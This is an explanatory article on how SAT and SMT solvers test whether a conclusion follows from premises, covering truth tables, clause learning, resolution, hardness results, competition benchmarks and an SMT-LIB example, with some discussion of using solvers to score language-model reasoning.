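# How SAT and SMT solvers check whether a conclusion follows from premises, and their use as a reference for logical reasoning

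## What does it mean for a conclusion to follow, and how does a satisfiability check test it?

SAT and SMT solvers are programs that decide whether a set of statements in a formal notation can all be true together. A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") handles statements that combine true-or-false parts with "and", "or", "not" and "if". An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") also handles statements about numbers, functions and other kinds of data. Engineers use both to find faults in chip designs and software, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to check the reasoning of language models. All these uses work because a program that can test whether statements can be true together can also test whether a conclusion follows from premises.

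In 1928 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic holds universally. This was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no procedure solves it in general. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), researchers then looked for special cases that a machine can decide, and for rules of thumb that often work on the rest. The difficulty comes from the words "all" and "some". Propositional logic doesn't use them and has a procedure that always finishes, so the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

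### Formulas, cases and models

A formula of propositional logic consists of variables, each of which stands for a sentence that is true or false, and connectives that join them. Let r stand for "it rained" and w for "the path is wet". Then "if it rained, the path is wet" becomes r → w, and "the path is not wet" becomes ¬w. A case assigns true or false to every variable. For example, in one case it rained and the path is wet, and in another it rained and the path is dry. Two variables give four cases, and n variables give 2ⁿ.

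Each connective has a fixed rule for working out the truth of the whole from the truth of the parts. The formula ¬w is true exactly when w is false. The formula r → w is false only when it rains and the path is dry, and true in the other three cases, including both without rain. Solvers use this rule for the arrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) calls the material conditional. The entry describes a long dispute over whether this connective captures the ordinary "if". Gottlob Frege, who put it at the centre of his logic in 1879, held that it leaves out the causal connection implicit in the everyday word.

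A model of a formula is a case in which the formula is true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to language models. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one model, unsatisfiable if it has none, and valid if it is true in every case. For example, r → w is satisfiable but not valid, "it rained or it did not rain" is valid, and "it rained and it did not rain" is unsatisfiable. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, because a formula is true in every case exactly when its negation is true in no case.

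Formulas about numbers work the same way, except that a case now gives values to the unknowns. Barrett and colleagues give a solver this puzzle: in 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver prints "sat", for satisfiable, and a model in which Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. The plus sign means addition in every case, and only the ages vary.

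*Verification with Z3* (2017), a set of University of Massachusetts Amherst lecture slides on the SMT solver Z3, uses the formula "if x > 10 then x > 20" to show the difference between satisfiability and validity. The formula is true at x = 0, where the condition fails, and false at x = 11. It is therefore satisfiable but not valid, and 11 is a counterexample because it makes the negation true. By contrast, "if y > 15 then y > 10" is valid because its negation would need a number above 15 but not above 10, and no such number exists.

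### When a conclusion follows

A conclusion follows from premises, or is entailed by them, when it is true in every case in which all the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces this definition to a 1936 paper by the logician Alfred Tarski. A case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false is a countermodel, and a single countermodel shows that the conclusion does not follow.

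Two arguments share the premise "if it rained, the path is wet". The dry-path argument adds "the path is not wet" and concludes "it did not rain". The wet-path argument adds "the path is wet" and concludes "it rained". A truth table lists the four cases and shows whether each formula is true in each one.

| It rained (r) | The path is wet (w) | r → w | ¬w | ¬r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
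| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The premises of the dry-path argument are r → w and ¬w. Both are true only in the bottom row, where it did not rain and the path is dry. The conclusion ¬r is also true in that row, so no countermodel exists and "it did not rain" follows.

The premises of the wet-path argument, r → w and w, are both true in two rows of the truth table. The conclusion r is true in the row with rain but false in the row without it, where perhaps a neighbour had the sprinkler on. The row without rain is a countermodel, so "it rained" does not follow.

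A conclusion can be true without following from the premises. Entailment requires the conclusion to hold in every case the premises allow, and the real world is at most one of those cases. For example, "if it rained, the path is wet" and "the path is wet" do not entail "it rained", even if it did rain. A false conclusion can also follow, if at least one premise is false. Someone who accepts the same rule but wrongly believes that the path is dry reasons correctly to "it did not rain" on a rainy day.

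The conditional r → w ("if it rains, the path is wet") is different from the claim that r entails w. The conditional is true on any day without rain, whether or not the path is wet. But r entails w only if no possible case combines rain with a dry path, and such a case exists, so r does not entail w. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A entails B exactly when A → B is valid, meaning true in every case.

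### Why the solver adds the negated conclusion

Write P for all the premises joined by "and", and C for the conclusion. The claim behind every solver-based test of reasoning is this:

P entails C exactly when P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable.

P entails C exactly when P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable. To prove this, first suppose that P entails C. In any case where P is true, C is true and ¬C is false, so P and ¬C are never true together. Now suppose that P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable. In any case where P is true, ¬C is not true, so C is true, because every formula is either true or false in each case. P therefore entails C. If P ∧ ¬C has a model, that model makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so it is a countermodel.

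To test the dry-path argument, a user gives the solver the premises r → w and ¬w, along with the negation of the conclusion "it did not rain", which simplifies to r. Together, r and r → w force w to be true, which contradicts ¬w, so the solver prints "unsat". To test the wet-path argument, the user gives it r → w, w and ¬r. The solver prints "sat" and, on request, a model in which r is false and w is true.

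Barrett and colleagues run the same test on a classic syllogism. They assert that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is a human, and that Socrates is not mortal. The solver finds these assertions jointly unsatisfiable, so it follows that Socrates is mortal. A solver's verdict depends on the formulas it receives. If the premises and conclusion were encoded as three unrelated variables, a SAT solver would find a countermodel in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version of this syllogism to explain that the conclusion follows by virtue of words such as "all" and "is", but not by virtue of "and" alone.

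People usually show that a conclusion follows by finding a proof, a chain of steps from the premises to the conclusion. In propositional logic, this method agrees with searching through the cases, because the completeness theorem guarantees that a formula is valid exactly when it has a proof. But someone who has failed to find a proof after an hour does not know whether one exists, while a search through the cases must end with an answer because the number of cases is finite. The same program can also solve the puzzle about Alice and Bob and test an argument, since both tasks use the same search.

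Checking the cases one by one soon becomes impractical. Thirty variables give more than a billion cases, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Solvers therefore use search methods that rule out large groups of cases at once, but they are still looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

A "sat" answer comes with a countermodel, which anyone can check by putting its values into the formulas. The countermodel also points to the gap in the argument. If it has a wet path and no rain, for example, that suggests the missing premise is "nothing but rain wets the path". An "unsat" answer covers every case, so no single case can confirm it. The user must either trust the solver or have it produce a certificate, a record that lets a small separate program confirm the answer. On harder kinds of formula a solver may also print "unknown", which means only that it stopped without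 deciding.

### Two queries and their four outcomes

If P ∧ ¬C is satisfiable, C does not follow from the premises. The premises rule C out if a second query, P ∧ C, is unsatisfiable. Otherwise they leave it open. Barrett and colleagues describe such a query as a check of whether something is possible under given assumptions. One of their examples tests whether an even 32-bit integer multiplied by another 32-bit integer can equal 1 in machine arithmetic. It cannot, so the query has no solution.

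| P with C | P with ¬C | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | C follows | Premises: r → w, ¬w. Conclusion: it did not rain |
| unsat | sat | C is contradicted | Premises: r → w, ¬w. Conclusion: it rained |
| sat | sat | C is undetermined | Premises: r → w, w. Conclusion: it rained |
| unsat | unsat | the premises are inconsistent | Premises: r → w, r, ¬w. Any conclusion |

Systems with different purposes use this pair of queries. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), which studies arguments with an unstated premise, runs both queries through SAT solvers to test whether a premise entails or contradicts a claim. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, run both through Z3. If only one query is satisfiable, they return the matching truth value, and if both are, they return "Unknown".

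Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the test as a product that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists the outcomes VALID, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and IMPOSSIBLE. SATISFIABLE here means undetermined, a narrower meaning than it has in logic. One sample rule grants parental leave to anyone who is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months. An employee writes that they are full-time with 18 months of service, the chatbot replies that they are eligible, and the check returns VALID.

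Suppose the employee had worked for only six months and the chatbot had replied that they were not eligible. This rule alone leaves that answer undetermined, because it grants leave to some people and denies it to nobody. Most readers would accept the answer anyway, which is the same mistake as in the wet-path argument. For a SATISFIABLE result, the product returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, so that the user can see which condition is missing.

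"Undetermined" is a definite finding that requires two models, one of the premises with C and one of the premises with ¬C. It is easy to confuse with a failure to decide. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to write formulas and call Z3, keeps a separate status for timeouts, syntax errors and the solver's own "unknown". *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for answers given by a language model. It separates a correct "Unknown", where neither C nor ¬C follows from the premises, from an "Unknown" that the model gives out of uncertainty although one of them does follow.

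Asking a language model about both C and ¬C gives a partial check on its answers. If C follows from the premises, ¬C is contradicted, and if C is contradicted, ¬C follows. If C is undetermined, so is ¬C. When the model's answers break this pattern, at least one is wrong, and a scorer can detect this without knowing the right answer.

### Why contradictory premises entail everything

A single query is not enough when the premises are inconsistent. If no case makes all the premises true, then no case makes them all true and the conclusion false. So every conclusion follows by the definition, and so does its negation. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

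The same result can be derived step by step. Suppose that it rained and also that it did not rain. Since it rained, "it rained or the moon is made of cheese" is true, because an "or" needs only one true part. But it did not rain, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other sentence. In terms of satisfiability, this happens because adding a formula to a set can only remove models, so a set with no models stays unsatisfiable whatever is added.

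An "unsat" for P ∧ ¬C can therefore mean either that C follows from what the premises assert or that the premises contradict one another. In the second case the result is vacuous, because the solver would return "unsat" for any conclusion. Real rule books contain such contradictions. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy with the rules "All employees get vacation days" and "No employees get vacation days", which cannot both hold once the company has an employee.

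Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by first testing the premises alone. They count a claim as entailed only if the premises are satisfiable and the premises with the negated claim are not. The two-query test also detects the problem. Any case that makes the premises true makes either C or ¬C true, so if both queries return "unsat", no such case exists. Running only one query can miss the problem, and the risk is greatest when a language model has written the formulas and may have introduced the contradiction.

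Tests of language models treat inconsistent premises differently, which affects their scores. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* defines its three labels by entailment and assumes that the premises are consistent, as is usual for curated test sets. *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a fourth label, "paradox", for a statement that the premises both prove and refute, and assigns it to a quarter of its items. In classical logic, if this label applies to one statement, it applies to every statement tested against the same premises.

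In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen language models a five-step chain of rules (if X₀ then X₁, and so on up to X₅), the fact that X₀ holds, and a further premise that X₂ is false. They asked whether X₅ is true, and the benchmark accepts only "Indeterminate" as correct. Most of the models had done well on plain chains of up to 128 steps, but on this test the instruction-tuned models, which give short direct answers, scored essentially zero.

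That result is weaker evidence of bad logic than it looks. Under classical entailment, conflicting premises entail every conclusion, including X₅, so a solver that ran only the query with the negated conclusion would answer "True", which the benchmark marks as wrong. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their label is a convention of the benchmark and that the prompt never told the language models to use it for conflicting premises. The low scores do show that these language models tend to follow the chain without addressing the contradiction, but the experiment cannot show how much of the failure comes from faulty logic and how much from the labels.

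### Why scoring a language model calls for a mechanical test

Researchers score a language model's reasoning by comparing its answers with reference labels, which are the answers they take as correct. Judging the quality of the writing can't replace this comparison, because language models produce fluent arguments whether or not the conclusion follows. Ganguly and colleagues stress that fluency is not evidence that a conclusion follows.

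Human labels are least reliable on undetermined items. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) examines data sets where people sort pairs of sentences into entailment, contradiction and neutral, and reports that agreement is lowest on "neutral" in many of them. It suggests that some annotators choose "neutral" because they find no strong grounds for either of the other labels, while others choose it because they find strong grounds for both. The two-query test distinguishes the corresponding logical cases, undetermined and inconsistent, although an annotator's "strong grounds" are a looser standard than entailment.

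A mechanical test also works on problems that no person has read. *Reasoning Core* (2025), a system that generates training exercises for language models, composes random premises about people in a room (for example, one is funny and another is not quiet) and a hypothesis. An automated theorem prover then labels each problem as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

The test can also check labels that people have already supplied. *TANSAR* (2026), a paper on editing stored facts, does this with two collections of logic problems. On 600 questions from ProofWriter, whose facts and rules are simple, a rule-based solver agreed with every reference label. On FOLIO, whose premises are more varied and come with formulas alongside the English, a SAT-based check agreed with 187 of the 199 labels it could test. The other 12 labels are not necessarily wrong, because the check only approximates full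 entailment. It applies "all" and "some" to a finite list containing the individuals named in the problem and one unnamed extra. A person has to examine each disagreement to determine whether the label or the approximation is wrong.

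## How does a SAT solver search for a countermodel?

To test whether a conclusion C follows from premises P, a SAT solver looks for a model of P ∧ ¬C. It gives values to a few variables, works out what else must hold, and undoes some of those choices when two requirements contradict each other. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction, so one contradiction rules out a large group of cases.

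### Clauses and Tseitin's translation

Nearly all SAT solvers take their input in conjunctive normal form, which is an "and" of clauses. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true in a case when every clause has at least one true literal. The rule "if it rained, the path is wet" becomes the clause ¬r ∨ w, which is true in the same cases as r → w. The query for the dry-path argument consists of the clauses ¬r ∨ w, ¬w and r.

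A clause rules out certain cases and allows the rest. For example, ¬r ∨ w rules out the cases with rain and a dry path. A clause with three different variables rules out one case in eight. A query is unsatisfiable exactly when its clauses together rule out every case.

Schoolbook rules turn any propositional formula into equivalent clauses, but the result can be enormous. The formula (p ∧ q) ∨ r becomes two clauses, p ∨ r and q ∨ r. An "or" of twenty pairs, (p₁ ∧ q₁) ∨ … ∨ (p₂₀ ∧ q₂₀), becomes more than a million clauses, one for each way of picking one variable from each pair.

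In 1968 the mathematician Grigori Tseitin published a translation that avoids this growth. It gives each compound part of the formula a new variable and adds clauses that define it. In (p ∧ q) ∨ r, let x stand for p ∧ q. The first three clauses below make x true exactly when p and q are both true, and the fourth is the original formula with x in place of p ∧ q:

- ¬x ∨ p
- ¬x ∨ q
- x ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q
- x ∨ r

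The same method turns the twenty pairs into 61 clauses, three for each pair and a long one that joins the new variables.

The four clauses are satisfiable exactly when (p ∧ q) ∨ r is. Any model of the original formula becomes a model of the clauses once x takes the value of p ∧ q. Conversely, any model of the clauses gives x the value of p ∧ q, so the fourth clause makes (p ∧ q) ∨ r true. The clauses are not equivalent to the formula, because the two are not true in all the same cases. If p, q and r are true and x is false, the formula is true but the third clause is false. Preserving satisfiability is still enough for an entailment test, which depends only on whether a model exists. If the solver finds a model, dropping the value of x leaves a countermodel in the original variables.

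### Decisions, unit propagation and backtracking

Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published the basic search in 1962 as a refinement of an earlier procedure by Davis and Hilary Putnam. It is usually called DPLL, after their surnames' initials.

Most of the solver's work is unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true, so the solver sets it. This may leave another clause with only one unassigned literal, in which case the solver repeats the step. Unit propagation alone settles the dry-path query, because r and ¬r ∨ w force w to be true, which contradicts ¬w. It also settles the wet-path query, where it gives both variables a value without a conflict.

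When propagation can't assign any more values and some variables still lack one, the solver makes a decision by picking one of those variables and guessing true or false. Propagation then starts again. If all the literals in a clause become false, the solver has reached a conflict. It backtracks, undoing its assignments back through the most recent decision for which it has tried only one value, and tries the other. If both values of the first decision fail, the formula is unsatisfiable. If every variable gets a value without a conflict, the solver has found a model.

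Unit propagation takes up most of a solver's running time. To speed it up, a solver with two watched literals monitors only two literals in each clause and revisits the clause when one of them becomes false. This is safe because a clause with two literals that are not false cannot yet force an assignment.

### Learning from a conflict

A DPLL search does not record why a branch failed. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented GRASP, a solver that does. Their method, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), is now the basis of most SAT solvers. To see how it works, suppose a host is planning a party under five rules, and each variable represents whether a particular guest comes.

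- ¬a ∨ b: if Ann comes, Ben comes.
- ¬c ∨ d: if Carl comes, Dora comes.
- ¬e ∨ f: if Eve comes, Fred comes.
- ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ g: if Ben and Fred both come, Gina comes.
- ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g: if Ben and Fred both come, Gina stays away.

The host wants to know whether any guest list obeys all five. Suppose the solver decides a, c and e in turn, setting each to true. It numbers its decisions. For each propagated value, it stores the number of the latest decision, called the value's level, and the clause that forced the value.

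| Level | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a true | decision |
| 1 | b true | ¬a ∨ b |
| 2 | c true | decision |
| 2 | d true | ¬c ∨ d |
| 3 | e true | decision |
| 3 | f true | ¬e ∨ f |
| 3 | g true | ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ g |
| 3 | conflict | every literal of ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g is false |

Conflict analysis works backwards from the clause that failed, ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g. The solver had set g to true because of the clause ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ g. Whichever value g has, one of these two clauses requires b or f to be false, so together they imply ¬b ∨ ¬f. Only one literal in this new clause, ¬f, belongs to the latest decision level, so the solver stops here and adds the clause to the formula as a learned clause.

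The analysis could have continued by replacing f with its cause e and b with its cause a. That would give ¬a ∨ ¬e, which bans a combination of two guesses. The learned clause ¬b ∨ ¬f is more useful because it also applies when Ben and Fred come for some other reason. The two rules about Gina already ban every case with both Ben and Fred, but unit propagation could not act on that ban until b and f were both true. With the learned clause, it sets f to false as soon as b is true.

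In the learned clause, b has level 1 and f has level 3, so the solver returns to level 1 and erases everything after it, including the decision about Carl, which had nothing to do with the conflict. With b true, the learned clause makes f false, and ¬e ∨ f then makes e false. The solver can now decide c true again, which makes d true, and give g either value. It prints "sat", with a guest list of Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora, and Gina optional.

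With five clauses, plain backtracking would do nearly as well as CDCL. But suppose the host adds the rule e ∨ f, "Eve or Fred comes", and the solver makes twenty unrelated decisions between a and e. Fred must now come whether or not Eve does, so no guest list with Ann can work. A search that only reverses its latest decision would hit two conflicts, one with Eve and one without, for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of the unrelated decisions, or more than two million in all. A CDCL solver needs only two conflicts. After the first, it learns ¬b ∨ ¬f, returns to level 1 and sets f and then e to false, which violates e ∨ f. From this second conflict, it combines e ∨ f with ¬e ∨ f and learns f. Fred comes, so Ben does not, and neither does Ann.

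Solvers choose the next variable with a branching heuristic, usually a score that rises when a variable takes part in a conflict and decays over time, so that the search focuses on variables from recent conflicts. They also restart, dropping all decisions but keeping the learned clauses, to leave unpromising regions of the search. They delete learned clauses that seem of little use, because storing and checking millions of them would slow propagation. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists clause learning, watched literals, restarts and clause deletion among the breakthroughs around the year 2000.

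Gains have since become harder to find. *SAT-ACT* (2026) describes a neural network that helps the solver CaDiCaL choose branching variables. On 1,200 formulas from the SAT Competitions of 2023 to 2025, the network cut total running time by about 10% and let the solver finish five more formulas.

### Why a learned clause follows from the original clauses

The step that combined the two rules about Gina is an instance of resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, resolution joins their remaining literals into a new clause:

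from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, infer A ∨ B.

When both starting clauses are true, A must be true if x is false, and B must be true if x is true. Either way the new clause, A ∨ B, is true, so it follows from the two starting clauses. A CDCL solver derives each learned clause by a series of such steps from clauses it already has, so every learned clause follows from the original formula, and adding it removes no models.

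Resolving x with ¬x leaves the empty clause, which has no literals. A clause needs at least one true literal to be true, so the empty clause is false in every case. Resolution derives only clauses that follow from the original ones, so if it derives the empty clause, no case makes all the original clauses true. Conversely, every unsatisfiable set of clauses has a resolution derivation of the empty clause, called a refutation.

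Suppose that the host wants to know whether "Ann and Eve do not both come" follows from the original five rules. The negated conclusion adds two clauses, a and e. A refutation takes five steps:

1. ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ g and ¬b ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g give ¬b ∨ ¬f.
2. ¬b ∨ ¬f and ¬a ∨ b give ¬a ∨ ¬f.
3. ¬a ∨ ¬f and ¬e ∨ f give ¬a ∨ ¬e.
4. ¬a ∨ ¬e and a give ¬e.
5. ¬e and e give the empty clause.

The conclusion therefore follows. The refutation doesn't use the rule about Carl and Dora, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The clauses that a refutation uses form an unsatisfiable core, from which a user can see which premises were enough to prove the conclusion.

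A CDCL solver reaches the same result by searching. It stops with "unsat" when it meets a conflict and has no decisions left to undo. Tracing that conflict back through the stored reasons yields the empty clause. Every "unsat" run therefore contains a resolution refutation, and solvers can write its steps to a proof file for another program to check.

### Why some formulas stay hard

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. SAT is in NP because checking a model takes one pass through the clauses. Cook showed that every problem in NP can be translated quickly into SAT. An algorithm that solved SAT quickly for all formulas would therefore also give quick solutions to scheduling, route planning and thousands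 of other problems.

Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but a proof would settle whether P equals NP, and existing methods are far from providing one. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in June that nobody could even prove that SAT has no algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the formula's length.

A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three literals, needs on the order of 2^(δn) steps for n variables and some fixed δ above zero. It is now in doubt because in October 2026 OpenAI posted a preprint with an algorithm that would refute it. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the exponent in the claimed running time grows like n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

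Even if the proof is correct, it has no bearing on solving in practice. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, assumed it was correct while independent reviewers were still checking it, and traced its constants. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time it guarantees is worse than trying every case until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, and no computer could write down a formula that large.

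NP-completeness leaves open whether a fast method for SAT exists, but some limits on clause learning don't depend on any conjecture. When a clause-learning solver reports "unsat", its run contains a resolution refutation, so the run can't be shorter than the shortest such refutation, whatever heuristics the solver uses. Some small formulas have only extremely long resolution refutations, so the solver needs an extremely long run to show that they are unsatisfiable.

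The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which encodes placing n + 1 pigeons in n holes with no two in the same hole. For eleven pigeons and ten holes, it has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and 550 clauses forbid two pigeons from sharing one. Counting the pigeons and holes shows that this is impossible, but resolution has no rule for counting, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of its shortest refutation grows exponentially with n.

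A second family of formulas constrains whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. In one example, each side of a triangle is a variable, and an odd number of the sides meeting at each corner must be true. The three corner counts then add up to an odd number, but the total must also be even because it counts each true side twice, once at each end. The same contradiction arises on any graph where an odd number of corners require an odd count and the rest require an even one. Tseitin introduced these formulas, and Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that they need exponentially long refutations on suitable families of well-connected graphs.

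Other methods handle both families easily. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, quickly solves the odd-and-even formulas. For the pigeonhole formulas, a solver can use symmetry. The pigeons are interchangeable, and so are the holes, so if any arrangement works, there is one with pigeon 1 in hole 1. The solver can add that as a clause and then treat the remaining pigeons the same way. Such a clause does not follow from the original formula. It can remove models, though never all of them, so like Tseitin's translation it preserves satisfiability but not equivalence.

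Leading solvers now combine these methods with clause learning. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that runs Gaussian elimination, symmetry breaking and variable elimination alongside its main search. The solver passes the formula from one method to the next and stops if any of them determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

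### Random formulas near 4.26 clauses per variable

Pigeonhole formulas are designed to be hard, but random formulas can be hard too. Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. The key quantity is the density, the number of clauses per variable. At low density a formula has many models, but at high density its clauses almost surely rule out every assignment.

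A short calculation gives an upper bound on the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Each three-literal clause is true under seven eighths of the assignments, so with n variables and m clauses the expected number of models is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The actual change happens at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with very many models raise the average.

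The satisfiability threshold is the density at which large formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. Panchenko (2026) gives its history in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*. Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that the threshold exists for every clause length, and proved it for clauses of two literals, where it is one clause per variable. For longer clauses, Ehud Friedgut later showed that the switch happens within a band of densities that narrows as the number of variables grows, but the band could still have drifted. Carenini ruled out this drift in 2026 for every clause length of three or more.

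Physicists had predicted a threshold of about 4.267 for 3-SAT, using methods for disordered magnets. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) proved in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* that the threshold is no higher than the predicted value, 4.26678. According to Panchenko, it is still open whether the prediction is exact for every clause length. Panchenko also shows that in almost every large formula above the threshold, every assignment of truth values violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

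Random formulas are typically hardest at the same point, where about half of them are satisfiable. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) uses an equation from 1996 for the critical number of clauses, which gives 853 clauses for 200 variables. Below this threshold, a solver usually finds one of many models. Far above it, conflicts come early and refutations are shorter. Near it, models are rare or absent, and the solver must search deeply to find one or show that none exists. The benchmark behind that paper limits its hard random formulas to between 200 and 400 variables. For 3-SAT formulas with thousands of variables, it uses a density about 0.1 lower.

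### The size of formulas that solvers handle in practice

The formulas that engineers need to solve are often far larger. Each year the SAT Competition runs new solvers on a fresh selection of formulas, many from hardware and software verification. The 400 formulas in the 2025 main track have a median of 24,367 variables and about 259,000 clauses, and the largest has more than 117 million variables (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*). A truth table for the median number of variables would have about 10⁷³³⁵ rows.

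The best solver in that track, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of the 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). It missed 73, so it must have solved at least 127 of the 200 formulas with the most variables. The organisers counted an "unsat" answer only if a separate checker confirmed the proof. In the parallel track, the winner, MallobSat, solved 337 formulas within 1,000 seconds.

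A formula's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty, since a pigeonhole formula with a few hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that relies on resolution alone. Formulas from engineering usually have structure that random ones lack. In Tseitin's translation of a circuit, most variables represent gate outputs, and unit propagation sets them all once the inputs are fixed. A conflict also tends to involve only a small part of a large design, so the clauses the solver learns from it stay short and useful. This structure explains much of the success of clause learning, but no known simple measurement reliably predicts how long a solver will take on a given formula.

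Better programs account for much of the progress. Biere (2023) ran 25 winning solvers from three decades on the same hardware and found that solvers kept getting faster over that period. Sun and colleagues ran two CDCL solvers on the 2025 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The older Glucose solved 135 and the newer CaDiCaL solved 240.

Some recent improvements come from language models. Yu and colleagues had agents built on language models rewrite solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition over 70 rounds, testing each version on that year's formulas. The best version solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, while the 2025 winner solved 334 on the same machines, slightly more than its official count. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers created separate 2026 prizes for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned, and barred those solvers from the regular prizes.

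The 2026 competition used a different selection of formulas, so its counts do not show whether solvers improved on 2025. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the main-track winner, which pairs the symmetry-breaking program Satsuma with the solver Kissat, solved 276 formulas in up to 5,000 seconds each. The parallel winner, a version of Mallob, solved 300 with 32 processor cores and up to 1,000 seconds per formula. In the cloud track, Mallob solved 301 with 800 cores and up to 200 seconds per formula, which allowed five times as much total computing as the parallel track.

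## How does an SMT solver add equality, functions and arithmetic?

A shop's rule is "orders over 100 euros and members' orders ship free", and a customer places an order of 120 euros. Free shipping follows, but a SAT solver would report that it doesn't. In propositional logic, "the order is 120 euros" and "the order is over 100 euros" are two separate variables, so the solver can make the first true and the second false. It finds a countermodel in which the order is 120 euros, is not over 100 euros and does not ship free.

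The user could fix this by adding the premise "if the order is 120 euros, it is over 100 euros", but every other amount, sum and comparison would need its own premise. Names cause the same problem. "Cicero is Tully" and "Cicero was an orator" entail "Tully was an orator", but a SAT solver treats them as three unrelated variables. An SMT solver has the rules for numbers and equality built in, so the user only has to state the facts.

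### What a theory fixes and what it leaves open

When formulas mention objects and functions, a case needs more than truth values. For the argument about Cicero, a case consists of a collection of objects, the object each name refers to, and a list of the objects that were orators. For the shop, it consists of a number for the order's amount and truth values for "the customer is a member" and "the order ships free".

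A theory fixes the meaning of some symbols, which limits the cases the solver has to consider. Barrett and colleagues define a theory as a set of symbols together with a class of interpretations of them. In their example a + 1 > b, the theory of real numbers fixes the meanings of 1, + and > but not of a and b. Symbols that no theory fixes are called uninterpreted, and the solver may give them any meaning.

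A formula is satisfiable in a theory if it is true in at least one case the theory allows. Premises P entail a conclusion C in a theory if C is true in every allowed case in which P is true. As in propositional logic, this holds exactly when P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable in the theory. The proof is the same because every formula is still either true or false in each case. In "satisfiability modulo theories", "modulo" means roughly "taking for granted".

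Adding a theory can only remove cases, so every conclusion that follows without arithmetic still follows with it, and so do others. For example, without a theory, the symbol > could stand for any relation, including "is less than", so 120 > 100 would be false in some cases. The theory of real numbers rules those cases out.

### Z3, cvc5 and the SMT-LIB language

Two widely used SMT solvers are Z3, from Microsoft Research, and cvc5, developed mainly at Stanford University and the University of Iowa. Both are open source and read a common language called SMT-LIB. The initiative behind the language, described in *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), began in 2003. It publishes exact descriptions of the theories, so that "integer" or "array" means the same thing in every solver, and keeps a library of more than 400,000 test formulas.

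In SMT-LIB, the shop's question looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const amount Real)
(declare-const member Bool)
(declare-const ships-free Bool)
(assert (=> (or (> amount 100.0) member) ships-free))
(assert (= amount 120.0))
(assert (not ships-free))
(check-sat)
```

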